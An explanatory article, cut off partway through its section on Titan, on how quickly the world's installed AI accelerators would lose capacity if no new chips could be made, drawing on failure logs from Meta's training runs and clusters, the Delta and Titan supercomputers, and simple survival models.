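# How long installed AI chips would last if no new ones could be made

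## How a fleet of AI chips loses capacity

AI companies train and run their largest models on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Accelerators break, and operators also switch off working ones to make room for better ones. These losses currently have little effect on the world's total computing power because factories deliver far more new chips each year than operators lose. If deliveries stopped, the losses would determine how much computing power remained, and for how long. Nobody has observed such a stop, so estimates of what would follow rely on failure logs, the histories of retired supercomputers, laboratory work on wear, and assumptions about what operators would do.

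One reason people ask this question is that a war or disaster could stop the factories. Most advanced AI chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and *TSMC Risk*, an article in the technology strategy newsletter Stratechery, points out that Chinese missiles could easily destroy that source even without an invasion. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that replicating the supply chain would probably take more than a decade, even for technologically advanced countries.

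The other situation is an international agreement that bans some or all new AI chips. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a full halt on the production and sale of new accelerators. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a narrower plan, which they call a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train new models but could still make chips that only run approved ones, as three of the researchers, Barry Eichengreen, Will Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Such a ban leaves existing chips in place. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian says governments would need a plan for governing those chips in the meantime. He estimates that OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 chips over four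 to six months.

Slow attrition, meaning a small yearly loss of capacity, lets a country that has lost its supplier keep using its existing chips for longer. But it also requires the parties to a ban to monitor existing chips for longer.

### The hardware

An accelerator consists of a processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. Technicians in a data centre cannot replace a faulty HBM stack, so a memory fault can put a working processor out of use.

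Operators install accelerators in servers called nodes. Each node has its own ordinary processors, power supplies and network cards, and often eight accelerators, as in Nvidia's DGX H100. Nodes are mounted in racks, and in some newer designs the whole rack works as a unit. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, links 72 accelerators so closely that software can treat them almost as one large machine. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists eight-accelerator nodes and 72-accelerator racks among the most common configurations. Switches, cables and optical transceivers connect the racks, and fans or pumped liquid remove the heat.

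A large training job splits each calculation across thousands of accelerators, which must exchange results before the next step can begin. A fault in one chip, cable or piece of software can therefore halt the whole job. Such an interruption wastes time because the operators have to restart the job from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. Often, however, the hardware is undamaged and the fleet has lost no lasting capacity.

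### Three kinds of loss

A permanent failure takes an accelerator out of service until somebody repairs or replaces it. While factories are making new chips, an operator can replace a failed accelerator and keep the fleet the same size. A supply cut-off would not in itself make chips fail more often, but replacements would come only from spares and salvaged machines. Once those ran out, every permanent failure would shrink the fleet.

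Retirement means removing a chip that still works, usually because power is scarce and newer chips do more with it. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that an operator with a fixed power supply can either keep old chips or install new ones that earn several times as much revenue per kilowatt. A cut-off would remove the second option, so retirement should slow sharply. An old chip would then be worth running as long as its output was worth more than its electricity and upkeep. The hardwired pause is an exception, because its designers want the law to make operators phase out old training-capable chips, even those still worth running, once chips limited to running approved models are available in quantity.

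A fleet also loses capacity when failures elsewhere in the system strand working chips. One dead accelerator may idle the other seven in its node while technicians deal with it, and a failed switch may disconnect a whole rack. A large training job cannot use these stranded chips. A supply cut-off would make stranding worse because some parts could no longer be replaced, though technicians could recover some of the capacity by moving good accelerators out of damaged nodes to complete others. Which parts ran short would depend on the cause of the cut-off. A treaty that banned only accelerators would still let manufacturers produce switches, pumps and power supplies, while a war over Taiwan could stop production of many of those too.

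The rate at which chips leave data centres today is therefore a poor forecast of attrition after a cut-off. Retirements that would no longer happen raise today's rate, while replacements that would no longer arrive lower it, and there is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel.

### Measuring failure

Engineers usually report reliability as the mean time between failures (MTBF), which is the total operating hours of all units divided by the number of failures. If a thousand chips run for 500 hours each and ten fail, the MTBF is 50,000 hours, even though no chip ran for more than 500. The figure does not show how long a typical chip will last. People in their twenties, for example, die at a rate of roughly one in a thousand a year, which gives an MTBF of a thousand years, far longer than any of them will live.

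The annualised failure rate is the number of hours in a year divided by the MTBF. A year has 8,760 hours, so a fleet with an MTBF of 50,000 hours has 8,760 / 50,000 = 0.175 failures per chip per year of operation, or about 17.5%. Component makers often use a smaller unit, failures in time (FIT), which counts failures per billion hours. An MTBF of 50,000 hours is equivalent to 20,000 FIT.

Both figures average over chips of every age. The hazard rate does not: it is the failure rate at a given age among units that have survived to that age. If 1,000 accelerators reach their third birthday and 50 of them fail in the following year, the hazard in that year is about 5%, whatever happened to the rest of the original batch. A survival curve shows the cumulative result, the share of the original units still working at each age. Given the hazard rate h(t), the survival curve is

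R(t) = exp(−∫h(u)du), with the integral running from age 0 to age t.

Most chips leave the record before they fail, because the operator sells them or the study ends while they are still running. Statisticians call such a chip censored, because the record gives only a minimum for its lifetime. Suppose an operator installs 100 accelerators. Ten fail in the first year, the operator then sells 45 working ones, and nine of the remaining 45 fail in the second year. Counting the sold chips as failures gives a two-year survival rate of 36%, while counting them as survivors gives 81%. The proper method compares each year's failures with the number of chips still under observation. Since 90% survived the first year and 80% of those still present survived the second, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

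Even that estimate assumes that the chips sold were no better or worse than those kept. If an operator got rid of its most troublesome machines, its records would make the hardware look more reliable than it is.

### How the risk changes with age

The hazard rate of electronic equipment tends to follow what engineers call the bathtub curve. It is high at first, while units with manufacturing defects or bad connections fail. It then falls to a low and fairly steady level, where failures are more or less random, and rises again late in life as materials wear out. The height of the two ends and the onset of wear-out vary by type of equipment, and for accelerators the timing of wear-out is a major unknown.

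The Weibull distribution can describe each stage with one formula:

R(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β)

The scale η is the age by which about 63% of units have failed. The shape β determines how the hazard changes with age. The hazard falls if β is below 1, as it does among new units with defects, stays constant if β equals 1, and rises if β is above 1. The hazard of a single Weibull distribution cannot fall and then rise, so analysts combine several to model the whole bathtub curve.

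How the failure rate, or hazard, changes as chips age can matter as much as their average lifetime. For example, two fleets of new chips could each lose half their chips within four years, one with a constant hazard (β = 1) and the other with a hazard that rises steeply (β = 3). After two years, 71% of the chips in the constant-hazard fleet would still be working, compared with 92% in the other. After six years, the shares would be 35% and 10%.

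### From a failure rate to a shrinking fleet

Let S be the capacity of the installed base, that is, of all accelerators in service. Analysts measure it in arithmetic operations per second, or in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. If new chips add capacity at a rate P per year and the fleet loses a share δ of its capacity per year, then

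dS/dt = P − δS

A total cut-off sets P to zero. If δ stays constant, the capacity left after t years is

S(t) = S₀·exp(−δt)

where S₀ is the capacity on the day of the cut-off. The fleet halves every ln2/δ years, or 0.693/δ.

If the MTBF is 50,000 hours, every failure is permanent, and no failed chips are replaced, δ is 0.175 and the half-life is about four years. The average lifetime is longer, 5.7 years, because a minority of chips last a very long time. About 16% of the chips fail in the first year, slightly below the 17.5% annual rate, because fewer working chips remain as the year goes on.

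| MTBF (hours) | Yearly rate δ | Half-life (years) | Capacity left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29,200 | 30% | 2.3 | 22% |
| 50,000 | 17.5% | 4.0 | 42% |
| 87,600 | 10% | 6.9 | 61% |
| 175,200 | 5% | 13.9 | 78% |

The equation also covers a partial cut-off. If some production continues, the fleet settles at the level P/δ, where additions balance losses. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so chips added that year made up at least two thirds of the stock at its end. At a loss rate of 17.5%, the end-2025 fleet would not shrink if a blockade or treaty let through about a quarter of 2025's production.

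These results depend on what is counted as a failure. Lockwood's notes on reliability list 419 unplanned interruptions, including software bugs and network faults, during 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3.1 model. Counting all of them gives about one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, which the equation converts to a half-life of four years. Epoch AI counts only the 268 that involved GPUs and arrives at an MTBF of about nine years, or a half-life of a little over six. Epoch AI adds that even the GPU failures were not necessarily fatal to the chip, so the true lifespan could be longer than either estimate.

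δ should also refer to capacity, which is a different thing from the number of chips. At the end of 2024, on Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia's Hopper generation supplied 77% of the computing power of all Nvidia data-centre chips. The much older Volta generation supplied 2%. Every Volta chip in the world could have failed overnight and the total would hardly have moved.

### A fast-growing fleet is a young fleet

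When a fleet grows quickly, most of it is new. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019 to the end of 2024. At that pace, the fleet two years ago was 1/2.3², or 19%, of its present size. Even if all of those chips are still running, the other 81% of today's capacity is less than two years old. Losses raise that share, because older chips have had more time to fail. With a constant δ of 17.5%, it is about 87%.

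When capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, less than 2% of it is more than five years old, but five years after the supply of new chips stopped, all of it would be at least that old. For most of the fleet's remaining life, its chips would be older than almost any of them were when the supply stopped.

Failure records from the present fleet therefore mostly cover the chips' first two years, and estimates based on them can be wrong in either direction. Early defects may make the chips look less reliable than they will be in middle age. If wear-out comes late, the chips will look far more durable than they are. The wear-prone fleet described above, with β = 3, loses only 8% of its chips in two years. Extrapolating from those two years with a constant hazard would give a half-life of 16 years, four times the true figure.

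Growth also makes estimates of total capacity less sensitive to chip lifespans, which are poorly known. To estimate the installed base, Epoch AI subtracts failed chips, assuming that lifespans follow a bell curve with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Its sources give lifespans from three years to more than nine, so it repeated the calculation with means of three and nine. The estimated growth rate stayed at 2.3-fold, and the estimated total moved only between 3 × 10²¹ and 4 × 10²¹ operations per second. Lifespan would matter much more if the supply of new chips stopped. A chip installed on the day it stopped would have about a 2% chance of still working six years later if the mean lifespan were three years, and about a 98% chance if it were nine.

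## Failure logs from training runs and research clusters

Lockwood's 419 interruptions and Epoch AI's 268 come from the same table in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on how it built its Llama 3 language models. The table lists unexpected interruptions by cause, whether or not a chip failed permanently.

### Meta's Llama 3 run

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 H100 GPUs. During a 54-day stretch the job stopped 466 times. Engineers had planned 47 of the stops, for example to upgrade firmware. The other 419 were unexpected:

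| Cause | Interruptions | Per 100 GPUs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 6.1 |
| HBM | 72 | 3.0 |
| Other GPU faults (on-chip memory, system processor, silent data corruption, heat) | 48 | 2.0 |
| Software bugs | 54 | 2.2 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 1.4 |
| Unplanned maintenance of a server | 32 | 1.3 |
| Everything else | 30 | 1.2 |
| Total | 419 | 17.3 |

The right-hand column comes from dividing each count by the total time that the GPUs spent in the job:

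16,384 GPUs × 54 days = 884,736 GPU-days

884,736 / 365 = 2,424 GPU-years

419 / 2,424 = 0.173, or about 17 interruptions per 100 GPUs per year

Faulty GPUs and HBM account for 220 interruptions over 2,424 GPU-years, or about 9 per 100 GPUs per year. Adding the other GPU faults brings the count to Epoch AI's 268 and the rate to about 11. These rates assume that all 16,384 GPUs ran throughout. The job did useful work more than 90% of the time, so correcting for idle time would raise the rates by about a tenth at most.

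The published table contains an error that papers citing it have repeated. It lists faulty GPUs as the cause of 148 of the 419 interruptions, or 30.1%, but 148 is 35.3% of 419. A count of 126 would match the printed percentage, but the rows would then add up to 397. With 148 they add up to 419, so the counts are safer to use.

If each of the 220 GPU and HBM interruptions had destroyed a chip, a fleet losing chips at that rate without replacements would halve in about seven and a half years. Far fewer chips probably died. A GPU that hangs can work normally after a reset. A memory fault can stop a job even if the GPU then switches to a spare row of memory and keeps working. One defective GPU can also stop the job several times before engineers identify it, and each stop adds to the count. Meta did not publish how many GPUs it returned to service after a reset or repair, or how many it discarded.

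The paper says the job needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days, because software handled the other interruptions. More than three GPUs may have died, since software can drop a suspect server from the job and restart on another long before a technician finds out what is wrong with the first.

The log is more useful as an upper limit on the death rate. Meta's job needed all its GPUs at once, so a GPU that died while running would normally have stopped the job and been recorded in the table. The count could have missed some deaths, such as a chip that failed to come back after planned maintenance or one whose failure was recorded as a communication timeout. Still, the 16,384 chips are unlikely to have been dying at much more than 11% a year during those 54 days.

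### A later Meta run with fewer GPU faults

Meta has since published a similar log from a larger job. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 run, with eight GPUs per server, had 3.8. If the newer servers also hold eight GPUs each, the later rate works out at

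2.3 × 365 / 1,000 / 8 = 0.105,

or about 10 interruptions per 100 GPUs per year.

The causes of interruptions changed more than the total did. Faults in the GPU's computing circuits, previously the top cause, made up only 7.4% of interruptions in the new log. That is about 0.8 per 100 GPUs per year, compared with 6.1 for the "faulty GPU" category in the Llama 3 run. HBM became the leading cause at 22.9%, although its rate fell slightly, from 3.0 to 2.4. Another 18% of interruptions involved devices on PCIe, which connects a server's components. Some were GPUs and others were solid-state drives with a firmware bug. Depending on how many were GPUs, the rate for GPUs and HBM together is between 3 and 5 per 100 GPUs per year, about half the Llama 3 figure or less.

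Salpekar and colleagues credit the improvement in GPU faults to fixes for specific failure modes and to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". If engineers could fix most of the faults, then most of the "faulty GPU" events in the Llama 3 log were not permanent failures, and the 9 per 100 greatly overstates attrition. Isolation, however, reduces interruptions by taking GPUs out of training, so an operator with no replacements could report fewer interruptions every year while its usable fleet shrank.

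The same log shows that the number of interruptions is a poor measure of the number of bad machines. Thirty-seven interruptions came from invalid numerical results or silent data corruption, in which hardware produces wrong answers without reporting an error. Meta traced all 37 to seven servers, and some investigations took days.

The 32,000-GPU job lost 3% to 5% of its time to restarting after interruptions. For a job on 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. They redesigned the system so that a failure stops one group of a few thousand GPUs while the others continue, which raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

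The 18-minute estimate is more pessimistic than the rate in the 32,000-GPU log implies. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a job on 12,500 eight-GPU servers would be interrupted about 29 times a day, or once every 50 minutes. An interruption every 18 minutes corresponds to about 29 per 100 GPUs per year, nearly three times the rate in the log. A job that spans several buildings has more network equipment that can fail, which may explain part of the difference. Both figures count interruptions rather than dead chips, so the difference doesn't mean that accelerators in the larger job die three times as fast.

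### Meta's research clusters

A training run for one large model is an unusual workload. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers two Meta clusters that many researchers share. RSC-1 has about 16,000 A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100, and RSC-2 has about 8,000. The data cover 11 months, 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours (over 17,000 GPU-years), seven times the GPU time in the Llama 3 log.

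Software on these clusters tests each node every few minutes. If it finds a serious fault, it takes the node out of service and restarts the affected jobs elsewhere. To measure the failure rate, Kokolis and colleagues looked at jobs on more than 128 GPUs. They counted a failure when a node stopped responding, or when a job crashed within minutes of a critical fault on one of its nodes. RSC-1 had 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days and RSC-2 had 2.34. Each node holds eight GPUs, so the yearly rates are:

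RSC-1: 6.50 × 365 / 1,000 / 8 = 0.297, or about 30 per 100 GPUs

RSC-2: 2.34 × 365 / 1,000 / 8 = 0.107, or about 11 per 100 GPUs

These are failures of anything in or around the node that could stop a job. Network links, file systems, GPU memory and PCIe all contributed heavily. The two clusters have the same design and GPUs, but one failed almost three times as often as the other.

The rate on RSC-1 also ranged from about 2.5 to about 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days within the 11 months. The researchers could explain many of the swings. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in late 2023, until an update fixed it. In spring 2024 the team added a test for file-system problems, and failures appeared to rise because the software was now detecting faults that had probably existed before. That summer, bad network links on a handful of nodes raised the rate again. The chips aged by less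 than a year while the failure rate varied sevenfold, so wear cannot explain most of the variation.

Large jobs feel these failures most. If every node fails independently at rate r, a job on N nodes has a mean time to failure of

1 / (N × r).

A job on 16,384 GPUs occupies 2,048 of these nodes. At RSC-1's rate it would fail 2,048 × 0.0065 = 13.3 times a day, or once every 1.8 hours, which matches the projection by Kokolis and colleagues. For 131,072 GPUs they project a failure every 0.23 hours, or about 14 minutes. The Llama 3 run, which used 16,384 GPUs, averaged 3.1 hours between unexpected interruptions.

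The paper gives a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for 1,024-GPU jobs, which does not fit this formula. RSC-1's failure rate implies about 29 hours. For jobs four times as large, the paper elsewhere gives around 10 hours, which is much closer to the formula's 7.2. The projections for very large jobs are calculated from the measured node failure rate, so they do not depend on the 7.9-hour figure.

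Some nodes, which the researchers call lemon nodes, failed repeatedly, and routine tests did not catch them. The team identified 40 by combining several signals, including how many repair tickets a node had generated and how often it had crashed jobs. The 24 on RSC-1 made up 1.2% of the cluster but affected 13% of its daily jobs. Removing the lemon nodes cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%. GPUs accounted for 28% of the lemon nodes' faults, the servers' ordinary memory for 21% and PCIe for 15%. The rest included network cards, power supplies and the firmware that starts the server.

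This finding complicates the formulas in the previous section, which give every chip of the same age the same risk. If a small group of bad machines causes many of the failures, the average failure rate overstates how often a typical machine fails. After a supply cut-off, losses might then be rapid at first, as operators removed the worst machines, and slower afterwards.

Kokolis and colleagues report that staff swapped GPUs on RSC-1 at about three times the rate on RSC-2, and suspect that heavier workloads may be responsible. This is close to a measure of permanent loss, but they give only the ratio, which would be the same whether the clusters replaced 0.9% and 0.3% of their GPUs a year or 9% and 3%. The ratio does suggest that hard use increases permanent failures as well as interruptions. After a cut-off, operators would have reasons both to run their chips harder and to use them more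 lightly.

### Errors and replacements on Delta

Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, provides the count that Meta's logs lack. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, followed its 448 A100s for 895 days and its 608 H100s for 146 days. In that time, staff replaced four A100s because they would no longer start, and two H100s because of memory faults that the chips could not repair. The yearly rates are:

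A100: 4 / (448 × 895 / 365) = 4 / 1,099 = 0.0036, or 0.36%

H100: 2 / (608 × 146 / 365) = 2 / 243 = 0.0082, or 0.82%

Six replacements are too few to give precise failure rates. If failures occur at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 0.9% a year for the A100s and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100s. The intervals overlap, so these counts do not establish that H100s permanently fail at a higher rate. Even the top of the H100 range is far below the 9% that results from counting every GPU and HBM interruption in the Llama 3 log as a permanent failure.

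The A100s produced 14,821 errors that the researchers classed as critical, or about 13 per GPU per year. The H100s produced 1,821, or about 7 per GPU per year. Staff replaced only four A100s, one for about every 3,700 critical errors, so nearly all the A100 errors must have cleared on their own or after a reset, reboot or repair. Cui and colleagues do not give the share that a reboot cured.

Many of the errors had little to do with the health of the hardware. About 60% of errors on the A100s and 95% on the H100s came from the memory management unit, which controls how programs access memory. A buggy program can trigger these errors on a working chip. Another 26% of the A100 errors came from the GPU system processor, which takes over some of the driver's work. These errors usually froze the GPU until staff rebooted the node. Faults in NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, made up 13%,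 and only 54% of the jobs that encountered one failed.

#### How the H100s compared with the A100s

Delta's H100s were better than its A100s in some respects and worse in others. The H100s logged three system-processor errors, compared with 3,857 on the A100s, and no NVLink errors. Cui and colleagues attribute this to better drivers and to tighter integration, since Nvidia sells these H100s in one module with a CPU. The H100s in most AI clusters are separate components, so the improvement may not carry over to them.

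Uncorrectable memory errors were more frequent on the H100s, at one per 88,768 GPU-hours compared with one per 283,271 on the A100s. That is about 10 errors a year per 100 H100s and 3 per 100 A100s. Most of the difference comes from the amount of memory, which is 96 gigabytes on each H100 and 40 on each A100. Per gigabyte, the H100s' mean time between errors was only 24% shorter.

After an uncorrectable memory error, the GPU tries to replace the faulty row with a spare one. If that fails, it can still close the affected program and stop using the bad area. Together, these methods kept the H100 working after 92% of such errors. But the A100 and H100 can each remap at most 512 rows, even though the H100 has 2.4 times as much memory. The H100s recorded eight failed attempts to remap a row in 146 days, while the A100s recorded none in 895 days. Chips use up their spare rows as they age, and after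 a supply cut-off, operators couldn't replace a GPU that had run out with a new one.

#### What the replacement rate leaves out

Delta's replacement rate could understate the rate in AI training fleets for two reasons. First, its GPUs ran under mild conditions, with average utilisation of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, and liquid cooling that kept their mean temperatures at or below 40°C. Meta's research clusters ran at more than 80% utilisation, though this was measured differently, as the share of the cluster in use. Second, the count leaves out the testing period before Delta opened to users, when errors were about ten times as frequent and staff replaced defective hardware, so it covers only chips that were still in place after that screening.

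The replacement rate could also overstate how often GPUs became unusable, because staff chose when to replace them. They could order a new GPU when an old one kept having memory faults. Without that option, they might have kept some of the faulty GPUs for less demanding work.

#### How much spare capacity Delta would need

A preliminary version of the study shows how much one bad chip can distort an error log. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covered 1,168 GPUs, including 400 A40s that the final version leaves out. Over 855 days that included the testing period, the A40s and A100s logged 63,253 errors. Of these, 61% were memory errors that the GPU had failed to contain, and a single GPU produced 99% of those. One such error persisted for 17 days. Memory-management errors made up 30% of the total, NVLink errors 5% and system-processor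 errors 3%. Excluding the worst GPU for each type of error raised the mean time between errors on a node from 67 hours to 190.

The preliminary version reports that a GPU node was available 99.5% of the time, or down for about seven minutes a day. The final version reports 99.4% for A100 nodes and 99.3% for H100 nodes. These percentages describe temporary outages, most of which ended with a reboot. They would fall after a cut-off only if repairs took longer or faults became more common.

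Even short outages force the operator of a large job to keep extra machines. In the preliminary version, the researchers simulated a month-long job on 800 GPUs with a 1% chance of a GPU failure per hour. The job needed 160 extra GPUs (20%) if recovery took 40 minutes, and 5% extra if it took five minutes. The final version simulates a job on all 608 H100s. To stay available 99.9% of the time, that job needs 31 extra GPUs (about 5%) if recovery takes 2.2 hours, and 2% extra if it takes five minutes.

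The H100 nodes work 99.3% of the time, so on average only about one of the 152 is down, which takes out four GPUs. The 5% in spares is more than that because it also has to cover times when several nodes are down together. The estimate is also cautious, because the researchers assume that every critical error takes a node out of service, and most of the H100 errors were memory-management errors that a faulty program could have caused.

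An operator that sets aside 5% of its GPUs as spares gives up that capacity once and can use the same spares to cover temporary faults year after year, so the reserve does not count as attrition. Permanent failures, whatever their rate, would slowly use up the spares.

### Smaller runs

Older training runs had much higher interruption rates. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) cites the logbooks of OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model whose training on 992 A100s stopped more than 40 times in two weeks. That is over 100 interruptions per 100 GPUs per year, six times the rate in the Llama 3 run and ten times the rate in Meta's latest log. The causes included hardware, infrastructure and other outside factors. Better software, testing and operating practice probably explain more of the improvement than sturdier chips do.

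The survey also mentions BLOOM, an open model whose developers saw one or two GPU failures a week on 384 GPUs, or 14 to 27 per 100 GPUs per year. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a paper on another open model, reports hardware problems almost every week on 480 GPUs, or roughly 11 per 100 GPUs per year. The team kept four spare nodes and swapped one in whenever a node failed. Small runs like these give only rough rates, since a single defective server can account for a large share of the failures.

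Some published failure counts can't be converted into a yearly rate. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper about network faults, reports that a job run by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, recovered from more than 100 failures over several weeks on more than 10,000 GPUs. The rate can't be calculated without the exact number of weeks. The paper also reports 38,236 explicit failures for a ByteDance system that trained on 9,600 GPUs for three months and spent 97% of the time on useful work. A single job is unlikely to have stopped that often and still been so productive, so the count probably covers many jobs.

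### Newer chips

The failure logs so far come mainly from Nvidia's A100 and H100, and none covers Google's TPUs or Chinese accelerators. If chip production stopped in the future, much of the installed capacity would be newer chips, starting with Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

Blackwell systems seem to have been unreliable at first. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, lists "GB200 Unreliability" and "Backplane Downtime" among its topics. The backplane connects the 72 accelerators in a GB200 rack. Early problems like these do not always last. On Delta, for example, system-processor errors were common on the A100s but almost absent on the H100s.

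Memory could be a more lasting problem. A Blackwell GPU has up to 192 gigabytes of HBM, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of operations during a training run on 504 GPUs. That is twice as much as each of Delta's H100s has. If errors per gigabyte stayed at the H100 level, every 100 Blackwell GPUs would have about 20 uncorrectable memory errors a year. Blackwell uses a newer type of HBM, so the real figure could be quite different, and most errors probably wouldn't permanently disable a chip. Still, comparing Delta's A100s and H100s suggests that chips with more memory have more memory faults.

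Rack design also affects how many GPUs a single fault can idle. Kokolis and colleagues expect that with systems such as the GB200, operators will have to repair whole racks instead of single servers. A fault could then idle 72 GPUs instead of eight, unless operators can keep the rest of the rack running.

### The rates side by side

The table below converts each record to events per 100 GPUs per year. Exposure is the number of GPUs multiplied by the years of observation.

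| Study | Hardware | Exposure (GPU-years) | Event counted | Yearly rate per 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (OPT-175B) | 992 A100s | 38 | Interruptions from all causes | Over 100 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 H100s | 2,424 | Unexpected interruptions from all causes | 17 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 H100s | 2,424 | Interruptions from faulty GPUs and HBM | 9 |
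| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 GPUs | Not given | Interruptions from all causes | 10 |
| Kokolis and colleagues, RSC-1 | About 16,000 A100s | Over 17,000 with RSC-2 | Node failures that stopped large jobs | 30 |
| Kokolis and colleagues, RSC-2 | About 8,000 A100s | Over 17,000 with RSC-1 | Node failures that stopped large jobs | 11 |
| Cui and colleagues, Delta | 448 A100s | 1,099 | Critical errors | 1,350 |
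| Cui and colleagues, Delta | 608 H100s | 243 | Critical errors | 750 |
| Cui and colleagues, Delta | 448 A100s | 1,099 | GPUs replaced | 0.36 |
| Cui and colleagues, Delta | 608 H100s | 243 | GPUs replaced | 0.82 |

The highest rate is thousands of times the lowest, almost entirely because the researchers counted different things. Only the last two rows count chips that were permanently removed from service. Both rows come from one lightly loaded university machine, so a heavily used AI fleet could well lose chips several times as fast. A loss of 1% to 3% a year would be consistent with both Delta's replacements and Meta's logs, but it is a guess about chips in their first few years, and no Meta paper contains the replacement count needed to test it.

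### Why low losses in young chips prove little

Some of these records show the early part of the bathtub curve, when failure rates fall. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of language models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, attributes some interruptions to using a brand-new cluster, where faulty GPUs are more likely. Delta's tenfold drop in errors after its testing period fits the same pattern.

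The later rise in failures is harder to find. Cui and colleagues found no clear trend in the error rate of Delta's GPUs after the testing period. This is mildly reassuring for the A100s, since the data cover two and a half years. But errors outnumber replacements by so much that a gradual rise in permanent failures could easily go unnoticed.

Delta's four A100 replacements are compatible with very different futures. Suppose that all 448 A100s were new at the start, so that about 0.9% failed in 2.45 years, and that their lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution. The shape β then determines what happens next:

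| Shape β | Hazard | Half-life (years) | Share still working after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant | 190 | 98% |
| 3 | Rises steeply | 10 | 88% |
| 5 | Rises very steeply | 6 | 46% |

The half-life of 190 years assumes that the low early failure rate continues indefinitely, but the other two cases fit the first two and a half years equally well. More data from young chips would shrink the margin of error on the replacement rate, but it will stay unclear how the rate changes as chips age until someone has tracked failures in a large number of older accelerators.

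## Whole-life records from supercomputers

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee kept such a record for Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs. Titan was in service from late 2012 until 2 August 2019, according to Wang, Oral and colleagues in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*. Each node held one GPU and one ordinary processor. Staff inventoried serial numbers and logged errors, so researchers could later work out how long each GPU had run, where it had been and whether it had failed.

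Titan still ranked 12th among the world's supercomputers just before it closed, when its components were seven years old, according to HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019). Oak Ridge chose to shut it down, so the GPUs still working on the last day are censored units, meaning that the records give only their minimum lifetimes.

### Three good years

Brittle solder caused an early fault in Titan that delayed the machine's final acceptance. HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification* traces the fault to the solder compounds that Cray, the manufacturer, had used, and not to Nvidia. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports that over Titan's life, staff had to rework the mechanical assembly of the GPUs twice and their circuit boards once.

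Engineers had projected one GPU failure a day on Titan, but once it was in regular use the rate was one a week, according to Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*. That is 52 failures a year among 18,688 GPUs, or about 0.28 per 100. The figure comes from a study of the first two years and counts failures that stopped jobs rather than dead GPUs.

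The inventories give a rough idea of how many GPUs staff removed. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) counts 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed in Titan before 2016. Titan had room for 18,688 at a time. If the data are complete and nearly every slot was full, staff had removed only about 630 GPUs by the start of 2016. That would mean about 97% were still in place after three years, a loss of roughly 1.1% a year.

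At a constant loss rate of 1.1% a year, half the GPUs would have lasted more than 60 years. Delta replaced an even smaller share of its A100s, 0.36% per year over two and a half years. But Titan's losses were much higher in its fourth year than in its first three.

### The failures of 2016

GPU failures on Titan began to increase in July 2015. In the first two months of 2016, double-bit memory errors caused 47 job failures, compared with 58 in all of 2015. Zimmer and colleagues say the scale of the problem became apparent only in April 2016, after a large group of losses. At the peak, when Titan had been in service for about three and a half years, it was losing an average of 12 nodes a day. A year at that rate would have affected 4,380 nodes, or 23% of the machine.

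It took until late 2016 to find the cause. The chip itself was sound, but the card that carried it had a manufacturing fault. Wang and colleagues explain that the card contained a resistor that was not sulphur-resistant, so silver sulphide formed on it and eventually broke the circuit. The damage was permanent, and the remedy was to replace the whole GPU module. This could happen even when the GPU was not working, as long as there was current in the component.

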